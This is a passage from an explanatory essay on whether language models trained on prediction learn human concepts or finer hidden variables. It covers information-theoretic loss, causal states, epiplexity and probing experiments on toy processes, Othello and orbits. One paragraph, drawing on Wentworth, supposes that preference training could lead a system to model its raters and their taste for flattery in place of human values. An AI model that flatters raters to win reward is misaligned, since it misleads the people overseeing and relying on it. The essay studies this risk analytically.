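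None of the letter-writers' new employers would know about the company's troubles, but "a firm in trouble" is an ordinary concept. Pooling has to do more than gather scattered facts under a familiar concept if it is to produce a variable that people lack. Farrell and Shalizi accept this as a possibility in a later essay, *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They call any simplified representation of something complex a coarse-graining, and write that some of those inside a language model "may be orthogonal to any human concept". So even two of the leading proponents of the cultural-technology view don't take it to guarantee that a model's internal concepts are human. The view does imply that whatever the model contains came from a human record.

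Chess shows how far pooling can take a model without new concepts. Replying to Yudkowsky, a commenter called titotal imagines a future GPT trained only on human games. In this scenario, the model would mostly learn the psychology of players like Magnus Carlsen and would play human chess, so a program built to win, such as Stockfish, would beat it easily. *Transcendence* (2024) reports that models trained to predict the next move in games by players up to a particular rating could play better than the best of those players.

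The models managed this only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely predictions more often. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest are spread evenly over six different mistakes. An accurate predictor gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. If it picks moves in those proportions, it errs as often as the players do, but if it always picks the most likely move, it never errs in this position. *Transcendence* compares this to a majority vote, which cancels out people's mistakes when they make different ones.

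The predictions and the log loss are the same at both temperatures. The better play comes from how people use the predictions, and it requires no idea about chess that the players lacked. Like a vote, low temperature also keeps any mistake that most of the players share. If 60% of them fell for the same trap, the model at low temperature would fall for it every time. Shlomi's point about the order of text suggests how a model could play even better. When a record names the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor has to find moves that fit a win, and Shlomi thinks it could reach superhuman play when told who wins.

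### What nobody wrote down

Text also leaves out what its writers didn't notice. Dennett remarks that people come to believe only those facts around them that bear on their interests. He could easily learn the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room he's in, but he typically doesn't, and he wouldn't mention it in a letter describing the room. A model trained on film of the room could learn the ratio, but one trained on letters gets only what interested the people who wrote them. If a distinction never affected anybody's words, no predictor can learn it from those words, however much computation it uses.

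However, people's words depend on many things they don't notice. English speakers write "a lovely old French clock" and hardly ever "a French old lovely clock", though few of them could state the rule. In his essay on card catalogs, Shalizi writes that much of a cultural tradition consists of formulas and templates, many of which even people deeply immersed in it don't consciously articulate. He adds that large models have learned nearly all of them. This is good evidence that a model can track distinctions that the people who wrote its training text didn't know they were making. But linguists have described the order of adjectives, so a model that has learned it makes finer distinctions than the typical writer is aware of, but no finer than those experts know.

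A more interesting case would be a cause that no one had noticed. Suppose old pipes are leaking lead into a town's water. Residents write to relatives about stomach aches, short tempers and children who have fallen behind at school, and each blames something different. No letter mentions lead. But the lead makes these complaints turn up together more often than in other towns, so when a letter mentions stomach aches, a predictor can lower its loss on the rest of the letter by tracking whatever connects the complaints.

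As with Brahe's records of Mars, a cruder variable might do nearly as well, such as "a town where people have many complaints", unless lead poisoning affected the letters differently from other misfortunes. A model can learn from text only about things that affected people's words, but these include much that people never noticed.

### When a predictor would hold human values as a concept

The anchoring view matters most for human values, because people would like AI systems to pursue them. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, asks whether a system trained only to predict would learn to represent human values in a form that people could find and use.

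Accurate prediction alone wouldn't give a model human concepts. Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule of some people. It could predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values. But nothing in it would correspond to "values" until someone worked out which patterns of molecules to look for. The same goes for trees in a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest. Yet real neural networks often represent "tree" simply, by the activity of one neuron or by a direction in the activity of a few.

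Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, which is a summary of the information about something that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a trunk have no predictable effect on the other side of the valley, because the jostling of the air in between swamps any effect they have. A predictor that can't pass around enormous amounts of information therefore does well to keep only the summary. The simulation doesn't need a summary, because it carries all the detail all the time.

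On this account, a predictor's limits push it towards concepts like ours, and Dennett's Martians could do without them only because they had no such limits. Wentworth expects real systems to lack that kind of capacity for the foreseeable future. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He is fairly confident that the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, since cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. He later complained that nearly everyone he talked to had missed this distinction.

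One reviewer of the post argues that natural abstractions depend on the learner as well as the world. Brains and image-recognition networks both tend to pick out patterns that recur and occupy one region of space, so neither forms the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part". A model trained only on text has no spatial input, and closeness for it means appearing nearby in a document. It may still arrive at human concepts, but this argument gives less reason to expect that than it does for image-recognition networks. Researchers can check by comparing the model's internal concepts with people's.

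The same reviewer sees an easier route for models trained on language. Such a model will have read the phrase "human values" many times, so it will have a concept of what people mean by it, whether or not human values form a natural abstraction. But people use the phrase in contradictory ways. The reviewer would not want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase, and would expect it to produce a lot of performative virtue and little improvement in the world.

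More predictive power could also lead a model past the shared concept without simulating molecules. Wentworth discusses this possibility for later training, when people give a system examples of what they want. These examples are never perfect. Raters might, for instance, prefer answers that flatter them. If the ratings are few and noisy, the system may do best by relying on its existing concept of human values, but if they are good enough to show how raters behave, it can do better by modelling the raters, including their preference for flattery. The data would therefore have to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the process that produced it, and Wentworth warns that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. Even if the system already had a simple representation of human values, he gave this training step only a 10–20% chance of working.

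Next-token prediction has the same structure, with far more data. What an author means by "fair" in an article about taxes depends on the author's party, the decade and the intended readers. A weak predictor can use a single concept of fairness, but a stronger one lowers its loss by learning how each kind of author uses the word. This requires far fewer resources than a Martian has. The model may also keep the shared concept as a compact summary of what these uses have in common. Even then, someone who told the model to be fair would have to make sure it was using the shared concept rather than the concept of whichever group's writing the request resembled.

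## How much a finer variable lowers the training loss

A model that learns how each kind of author uses "fair" predicts some words better than a model with a single concept of fairness. An exact formula from information theory shows which distinctions lower the training loss and by how much. It also helps explain when a limited predictor predicts better by ignoring a distinction.

### The cost of merging two groups

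Suppose that half of all writers, when either word would do, write "maybe" 90% of the time and "perhaps" 10% of the time. The other half use the two words equally often. A predictor that separates the groups gives "maybe" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. A predictor that pools them can do no better than the average, 0.7, and its expected loss per choice is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.881 \text{ bits}.$$

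With the groups separated, the expected loss is 0.469 bits for the writers who prefer "maybe" and 1 bit for the others, or 0.735 bits on average. Separating them lowers the loss by 0.147 bits per choice, calculated from the unrounded values.

The same subtraction works for any variable. Let $F$ be a fine variable and $C$ a coarse one, so that each value $f$ of the fine variable falls inside one coarse category, $c(f)$. Let $X$ be the next token. Replacing $F$ by $C$ raises the expected log loss by

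$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X\mid F)}{p(X\mid C)}\right] = \sum_f p(f)\sum_x p(x\mid f)\log\frac{p(x\mid f)}{p(x\mid c(f))}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions. It measures the extra loss from predicting with the coarse distribution when the text follows the fine one. Here it is 0.168 bits for the writers who prefer "maybe" and 0.126 bits for the others, which again averages 0.147. This average is the conditional mutual information $I(X;F\mid C)$, the information that the fine variable adds about the next token for a predictor that already has the coarse one.

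The average is never negative, and it is zero only if every subgroup has the same next-token distribution as the whole category. If left-handed and right-handed people wrote exactly alike, a model would gain nothing by separating them, however much handedness mattered to the writers. Hong (2026) similarly proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that if a language model's internal state merges histories with different next-token distributions, the loss rises by exactly the average KL divergence, and no later processing of that state can separate them again.

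The formula gives the same saving of 0.147 bits whether the two groups are Scots and Canadians or groups that no linguist has ever noticed. But the saving depends heavily on how much the groups differ. If they wrote "maybe" 72% and 68% of the time, a gap one tenth as wide, the saving would be about 0.0014 bits, less than a hundredth as much. For small gaps, the saving is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so subtle distinctions reduce the loss very little each time they apply.

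The model also has to work out from the earlier text which group a writer belongs to. If it guesses right 80% of the time, its best predictions for "maybe" are 0.82 and 0.58 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, and the reduction in loss shrinks from 0.147 bits to 0.051. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) uses a statistical model of text in which each document has its own hidden context, such as friends meeting in a bar, which makes "beer" a likelier next word. The paper splits the log-perplexity into the loss of a predictor that is told the context and the extra loss of a predictor that has to estimate it from the document. A finer variable that would lower the loss if the model were told its value can therefore lower it very little when the text gives too few clues to that value.

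### Fifteen millionths of a bit per token

Suppose the choice between "maybe" and "perhaps" arises once in 10,000 tokens and the context reveals the group. Separating the groups then lowers the average loss by about 0.000015 bits per token. Over ten trillion tokens of training text, the total reduction is about 147 million bits, or 18 megabytes.

The saving per token determines how strongly training pulls the model towards the distinction. Suppose training updates the model after every million tokens and the model's loss is 2 bits per token. The choice comes up about 100 times in those million tokens, so separating the groups would save about 15 bits out of 2 million. Chance differences between one million tokens and the next are much larger than that. The model will tend to learn distinctions that save more first, and training may end before it learns this one. But the pull keeps the same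 direction over ten million updates, while the chance differences largely cancel.

The total of 147 million bits determines whether the variable repays its description. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model $H$ of some data $x$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H) - \log_2 P(x\mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and the other term is the number needed to encode the data with its help. You could think of this as sending the ten trillion tokens to someone who has no model. You have to send the model first, and then the text in compressed form. Separating the groups makes the compressed text 147 million bits shorter, but the model now needs instructions for recognising each group. If those take a million parameters of 16 bits each, they add 16 million bits, and the variable repays them about nine times over.

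If the choice arose only once in ten billion tokens, it would occur 1,000 times in training and the total saving would be 147 bits, or about 18 characters of plain text. Storing a second probability for "maybe" with useful precision would take only about 5 bits, but the instructions for telling the groups apart would hardly fit in the remaining 142.

In ordinary training, the loss doesn't include the bits needed to describe a distinction. A developer fixes the size of the network in advance and adjusts its weights to lower the loss. But if a distinction saves fewer bits than it takes to describe, the data contain too little evidence to tell it from a coincidence, and a model that learned it could easily do worse on new text.

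A variable that affects many words can lower the loss much more than one that affects only a few. Suppose the same two groups also differ in 500 other choices, each as common and as lopsided as the choice between "maybe" and "perhaps". The pull towards learning the variable and the total reduction in loss are then about 500 times larger, but the model still needs only one mechanism for recognising the groups. This favours variables like an author's age, country or illness, many of which have names because they affect so much. It could also favour some variables without names. A reader may never notice a cause that makes a thousand words each very slightly more likely, but a model may still learn it because the small reductions in loss add up over trillions of tokens.

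### Summaries that lose nothing

How fine would a predictor's variables have to be for it to reach the lowest possible loss? The formula implies that it can merge two histories for free when they have the same next-token distribution. A summary of the text so far is predictively sufficient if it makes only free mergers, so that someone who has the summary would gain nothing from seeing the full text. In symbols, a summary $S_t$ of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$ is sufficient if

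$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = P(x_{t+1}\mid S_t).$$

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives a small example. Someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands on A 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. To predict the next toss, a predictor needs only $s$, the number of As so far minus the number of Bs. The probability that the coin is the one favouring A is $4^s/(1+4^s)$. After AAB, $s$ is 1, so this probability is 0.8 and the chance of another A is $0.8\times 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.68$. The person tossing the coin never uses $s$, although it is the best thing a predictor could track.

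A model can have a sufficient summary of the context and still predict badly. Chedid divides a model's avoidable loss into the information that its summary leaves out and the errors it makes in turning the summary into probabilities. Suppose two equally common contexts have opposite next-token distributions, 0.9 and 0.1 in one and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. Giving them the same summary raises the loss by 0.531 bits even if the model makes the best prediction it can, which is 0.5 for each token. If it predicts 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the loss rises by another 0.029 bits. Better use of the summary would remove only the 0.029 bits. A researcher who sees only a high loss on some word therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the relevant distinction.

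Predictive sufficiency concerns only the next token, and as Hong notes, it is a weaker condition than sufficiency for the whole future. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1. Suppose a predictor starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If they are "10", the position in the cycle is uncertain, but 0 and 1 are still equally likely. The two histories have the same next-token distribution but different futures. The digit after next is certain to be 0 after "01", but has only a 25% chance of being 0 after "10".

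Distinguishing these histories therefore lowers the loss one token later than one might expect. A predictor that carries only a summary forward has to keep the distinction through a step where it doesn't affect the prediction. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can instead draw on the earlier text when the distinction begins to matter.

Computational mechanics, a theory Cosma Shalizi helped develop, assigns two histories to the same causal state if every possible continuation, however long, has the same probability after both. Causal states are the coarsest summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. Merging two of them raises a predictor's loss somewhere in the future, and splitting one doesn't lower the loss. For a predictor with unlimited memory and computation, the causal states of human text would determine exactly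 how fine its variables should be. Nobody knows what these states are, and their definition doesn't require them to match the categories people use.

### Why three hidden states can need infinitely many belief states

The causal states can greatly outnumber the states of the process that produces the data, because the process is always in one state, while the predictor has to track the probabilities of all the states, which make up its belief state.

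Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter of its new state with probability 0.8, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. A predictor is given these probabilities and the printed letters, but not the states. Before the first letter, it assigns each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, it raises the probability of state A to 0.8.

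Now a second A arrives. The process may have moved in the meantime, so before reading this letter the predictor gives state A a probability of $0.9\times 0.8 + 0.05\times 0.2 = 0.73$. Reading the letter raises this to

$$\frac{0.73\times 0.8}{0.73\times 0.8 + 0.27\times 0.1} \approx 0.956.$$

A third A raises it to 0.980 and a fourth to 0.984. Each additional A raises it by a smaller amount, so each produces a new belief state. Runs of As alone produce infinitely many belief states, and mixed sequences of letters produce many more. These belief states are also different causal states, because they give different probabilities to the next letter.

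Shai and colleagues write the update for any process of this kind as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, and the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving between each pair of hidden states while printing the letter $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. If you draw the belief states for three hidden states as points in a triangle, each letter squeezes the triangle into a smaller region towards one of its corners. Repeating this for every sequence of letters can produce a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. Mess3, one of the processes Shai and colleagues study, has three hidden states and a fractal set of belief states. They trained a small transformer on its output to see whether the transformer would develop the same pattern internally.

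Ideal prediction can thus require infinitely many distinctions even when the world has only three states. This only partly supports the view that good prediction needs more than a copy of the process behind the text, because the predictor can compute every belief state with one short formula instead of storing a list of them.

Most of the distinctions also lower the loss very little. In the example, the next letter is A with probability 0.611 after one A, 0.704 after two, 0.718 after three and 0.720 after four. If these histories were equally common, merging the belief states after one A and after two would raise the loss by about 0.007 bits per prediction made from those states. Merging those after three and four would raise it by about 0.0000035 bits, some two thousand times less. A real predictor could round off nearly all the infinite detail and hardly raise its loss.

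### Predictors with a time limit

Causal states assume a predictor that can carry out any calculation, however long. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead ask how much structure a predictor can extract from data in a limited time. They consider every program $P$ that finishes within $T$ steps and gives a probability to each possible dataset. For each program they add its own length in bits, $|P|$, to the expected number of bits it needs to encode the data $X$. The best program $P^*$ has the smallest total:

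$$P^* = \underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

The length of this program, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). The expected number of bits needed to encode the data using the program, $H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a predictor with this time limit should learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to it.

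A long series of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives heads and tails equal chances. The string 010101… has very little of either. In the earlier example, separating the writers who prefer "maybe" removes 147 million bits of entropy and adds 16 million bits to the program. The total falls, so the best program will separate these writers if it can recognise them within its time limit.

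That condition can rule out even an extremely useful variable. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. A predictor with unlimited time could try every seed, find the one that matches the bits seen so far, and predict the rest perfectly. For this predictor, the string contains only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a predictor that has to work quickly, the string has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Although the seed is a hidden cause that determines every bit, a fast predictor does best by treating the string as noise.

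### What is proved and what is conjectured

The result about the seed holds for any pseudorandom generator. A second theorem shows that any such generator raises time-bounded entropy by almost the full difference in length between the seed and the string, although a fixed calculation can never raise ordinary Shannon entropy. But nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist.

Pseudorandom generators can exist only if one-way functions do. These functions, which modern cryptography relies on, are easy to compute, but no fast program can reverse them with more than a negligible chance of success. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains that one-way functions imply pseudorandom generators, and that a proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. This would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but that no fast method can find.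 Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He firmly believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. If P = NP, neither one-way functions nor pseudorandom generators exist, and the theorems about them do not apply.

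Another theorem from Finzi and colleagues directly assumes that one-way functions exist and states that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. The proof uses a family of functions, each with its own secret key, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The data pair random inputs with the outputs of one such function. A program that stores the key predicts these outputs perfectly. Finzi and colleagues count the programs no longer than the logarithm of the key's length and show that, for at least one key, none of them achieves as small a combined length of program and encoded data as the program that stores the key.

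This result is much weaker than it may sound. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40, so for a trillion bits of data the theorem guarantees on the order of 40 bits of structure. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is far slower than what they see in some natural data. The proof also doesn't identify the key. The process that generates the data contains the key too, so the theorem doesn't show that a predictor needs a longer program than the generator.

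Another theorem shows that the order of the data can affect the loss. It needs a stronger assumption, that one-way permutations exist. These are one-way functions that pair each string with exactly one other of the same length. A fast predictor has a higher total loss when a text gives the output before the input, because it can't reliably work backwards. The difference is more than any fixed multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. The theorem generalizes the difficulty of a list that gives a product before its prime factors. It concerns how much remains unpredictable, and doesn't imply that the predictor will learn any additional concepts.

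The claim that matters most for finer variables is a conjecture by Finzi and colleagues, who think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor's program can be than the generator's, even if the predictor has more time. They reason that a generator can start from a hidden fact and work forwards, as a novelist does after choosing the murderer, while the predictor has to work backwards from the text. With unlimited time, a predictor barely longer than the generator could run the generator on every possible hidden fact and keep those that fit the text. If the hidden fact has 100 bits, that takes about $2^{100}$ runs.

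A predictor with limited time needs a better method, which makes its program longer. For the two biased coins, the predictor needs only a few extra lines to count tosses and turn the count into a probability, neither of which the person tossing the coin has to do. The conjecture is plausible because different generators probably need different methods of inference, with no single short method that works quickly for all of them. But this argument rests on the apparent lack of such a method, and one could turn out to exist.

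All of these theorems also concern very long data, and they allow a program any running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. A language model can do far less computation for each token. Finzi and colleagues suspect that smaller differences in running time, such as between quadratic or cubic time and higher powers of the length, also matter for machine learning, but their proofs don't cover them.

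### Gliders and lost detail

The Game of Life shows how a time limit can make new concepts useful. On a grid of cells, each alive or dead, a live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A predictor that has to predict the board after 1,000 steps needs only this rule if it has time to apply it 1,000 times, but with less time it can look for familiar patterns. A glider, for example, is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so in empty space it moves 250 cells diagonally in 1,000 steps. The predictor also needs to account for other patterns and what happens when they collide.

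The Game of Life's rule involves only cells and their neighbours. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but a predictor with little time needs them as a summary of what the cells do. Finzi and colleagues define this kind of emergence by comparing two predictors with different time limits. Both need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the predictor with less time needs a longer program to predict many steps, and the difference in length grows without limit as the board gets larger. The researchers haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. Their evidence that anything does comes from an experiment with a simpler, one-dimensional system.

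In this case, a predictor with enough additional time could drop the gliders and go back to the rule. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect that a predictor with more computation will instead learn more structure, at any realistic budget. In principle, the simplest program for predicting human text might simulate the physics of the whole world, but no real machine could run it. If they are right, a larger language model would keep adding distinctions instead of replacing them with a few simple laws. This expectation is based on how training usually goes, and the theorems don't establish it.

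Limited computation also reduces the detail a predictor can use. A Game of Life predictor that relies on gliders will get some cells wrong after a complicated collision, and a predictor of a pseudorandom string cannot recover the seed with the computation it has. Likewise, in text, "she is tired" may be the best variable a model has enough computation to use, as Dennett's and Wentworth's arguments for human concepts would suggest.

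People have limited time as well, and they named gliders because they couldn't follow every cell in their heads. A model has different limits. It sees far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can't stop for an hour to think about a single word. The best program depends on the time limit, so we have less reason to expect a model to settle on the same summaries as us. A summary that would take a person too long to learn may be quick for a model to learn, or the other way round. Epiplexity measures only the length of the program, so we can't use it to predict which concepts the model will end up with. A billion bits of familiar distinctions would count as the same amount of structure as a billion bits of distinctions that nobody has named.

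## Experiments in which the hidden process is known

Experiments can help show which concepts a limited predictor will settle on, a question theory leaves open. Researchers design a process with hidden variables they choose, train a model on its output, and look for those variables inside the model. They can't do this with ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the variables that produced it. But most of these processes are tiny, with hidden states called A, B and C, and people have no concepts for such states that could be compared with the model's variables. The experiments can therefore test whether a model trained on prediction learns distinctions that aren't explicit in its data, but not whether a person would have missed them. Chess is a partial exception, because people play the game and have names for much of what happens in it.

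### Looking for belief states inside a model

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of Mess3, the three-state process whose ideal belief states form a fractal. At each token, the transformer computed 64 numbers, called its activations. The researchers calculated the ideal belief state for every sequence, then used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the projected activations matched the belief states. They found one, and the points on it formed the predicted fractal.

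This method, known as a linear probe, can mislead, because a regression on many dimensions may find a pattern by chance. The researchers therefore fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the sequences, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training and was more accurate when the loss was lower.

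The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that represented only its next-letter probabilities would produce the same fractal. In Mess3, every belief state implies a different set of next-letter probabilities, and a linear formula converts one into the other.

Another process in the paper, RRXOR, can distinguish between these possibilities. It repeatedly outputs two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If a predictor knows where it is in the cycle and has just read the first random digit, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, whichever digit it read. But after a 0 the next two digits must be 00 or 11, and after a 1 they must be 01 or 10. A transformer could represent these histories identically and look back at the earlier digit later, but the trained model represented them differently. Distances between its internal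 states matched distances between the ideal belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-digit probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

The researchers found the RRXOR pattern only when they combined the activations of all the model's layers. Someone else has built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly at all, so a distinction may be present even when a linear probe doesn't find it.

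These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect the belief states of natural language to need more dimensions than a model has, which would force the model to compress them. They leave open what the compression would keep. It might keep distinctions that match human concepts, but experiments on Mess3 can't show whether it does.

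### From toy processes to language models

Later experiments bear on how this compression might work. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on processes made of several parts. Ten parts with three hidden states each have 59,049 joint states, so a single belief about all of them takes 59,048 numbers. Ten separate beliefs take only 20, and lose nothing if the parts are independent. The transformers learned separate beliefs. Early in training, they favoured these even when the parts depended on each other, although this made their predictions less accurate than the finer distinctions of a joint belief would have allowed.

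*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two agents that respond to each other's actions. The transformer was given only the record of both agents' actions, and it formed a separate belief about each agent's hidden state, which a probe recovered with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from a different history, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. This shows that the model uses the beliefs, which the probe alone couldn't establish.

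When the record blurred the agents' actions together, the separation broke down and the model could need more dimensions. Written text is also a blurred record of what people do, so a model of text might need variables that don't correspond to any single person or cause. Extending the result to text is speculative because the experiments used simple automata.

Transformers' belief updates also differ somewhat from the ideal formula. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traces this to the network's design, including attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens. The variables a model learns can therefore reflect its design as well as the process that generated the data.

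All of these models were trained on the process they were tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead took six existing language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and showed them 20,000 letters ("F Q V F Q" and so on) generated by an unfamiliar process. The researchers invented three of the four families of processes for the study, so the models had probably never seen those three before. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear probe could recover the ideal belief state with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Writing a different belief into the activations for the last ten letters moved the model's prediction towards what that belief implied, while writing in a random belief did not.

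The high $R^2$ values probably overstate the match. For most of the processes, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences without the long-range structure that makes belief states useful. The largest Qwen model typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses just the last three to five letters, and the researchers had selected processes that the models could predict well. They also couldn't establish whether the parts of the belief that don't affect the next letter influence later predictions.

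Still, these models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and they tracked the hidden states of processes that no author had described. That counts against the strongest version of the anchoring view, that a model can represent only what the people who wrote its training text had concepts for. It doesn't count against the more plausible version, which is about the most efficient way to predict human text, because strings of F, Q and V are nothing like human text.

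### Inference steps that the generator lacks

A model that tracks belief states has to do computation that the process itself never does. Finzi and colleagues studied how much extra computation this can take, using Rule 30, a cellular automaton made of a line of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers generated random lines of 32 cells and ran the rule for four steps. They removed the first $h$ cells of each starting line and trained a language model to predict the result from the remaining cells.

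If three cells are missing, there are eight equally likely starting lines, and the lowest possible loss on the whole result is 3 bits. With $h$ missing cells it is $h$ bits, and the models reached it when $h$ was small enough. The program that made the data only had to apply the rule to a complete line, but a predictor has to infer the missing cells from the first cells of the result and then use them to predict the rest. With three cells missing, it could do this by running the rule on all eight candidates and discarding those that don't match the result so far. Each additional missing cell doubles the number of candidates.

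The computation needed for the loss to level off grew exponentially with $h$, which fits this strategy. Rule 30 is thought to have no fast inverse, so a method that needs less computation may not exist. But the evidence for the strategy is this growth, and other strategies could need similar amounts of computation.

Recovering missing information takes much less computation when a good shortcut exists. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues used Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the one before. They drew a random table with a row for each of eight symbols, listing the probabilities of what comes next, and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model received the table with some rows removed, followed by the sequence. Suppose the row for B is missing and D has followed B in 12 of 20 cases so far. A good predictor would then give D a probability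 of about 60% after the next B.

The models first learned to look up the rows they had, and later learned to estimate the missing rows from the sequence. Their final loss matched the lowest loss a predictor could achieve by doing both. Epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model has learned, was higher when between one and seven rows were missing than when none or all were missing, because only the cases with some rows missing required both methods.

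The program that generated the sequences never estimates anything, so the models had learned a procedure that their data source lacked. This is good evidence that predicting sequences can require procedures that generating them does not. It is much weaker evidence that prediction rewards finer variables, because the generator already contained the missing cells and missing rows, and the models only found ways to infer them.

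### Larger patterns when computation is short

Rule 54, another automaton, comes closer to a case in which a model learns new concepts. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a line of 64 cells after 48 steps under three different rules. The models learned Rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, almost at once. They made no progress on Rule 30, but kept improving on Rule 54 as they trained for longer. Rule 54 produces gliders like those in the Game of Life, which collide in regular ways.

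Two models then predicted Rule 54 in different ways. One predicted the final line directly, while the other worked through the lines in between, so it could apply the simple rule repeatedly. With a small computing budget, the direct model achieved the shorter combined length of learned program and encoded data, and its epiplexity, the amount of structure it learned, increased with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly achieved the shorter combined length, and epiplexity dropped sharply.

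Finzi and colleagues conclude that a model without enough computation learns more and more kinds of gliders and collisions, while one with enough probably learns the short rule instead. This is plausible, but the length of a program doesn't show which patterns it contains.

Even on this reading, the gliders would not be finer than the cells, because each glider summarises several cells. If text works the same way, a model short of computation would tend to learn unfamiliar summaries rather than unfamiliar detail.

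### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The example of Tycho Brahe's journal depends on the assumption that a model which predicted the planets well enough would find the law behind their motion. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each treated as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of these positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

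To find out whether the model had learned about gravity, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. A model that already tracked masses and distances should learn this quickly and generalise correctly. Under Newton's law, the force is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's forces. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. Three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

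Part of this test was harder than it appears, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. A model can therefore learn very little about the mass from the recorded positions. This might explain errors in the size of the forces, but not why the formulas left out distance, which a model can work out from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues also trained models on the board game Othello and found that the models had learned something coarser than the true state of the game. After pretraining, the researchers taught each model new tasks whose answers depended on the board, and checked whether it gave different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.62, while a transformer without pretraining scored 0.84. The pretrained models tended to treat two boards alike when they allowed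 the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

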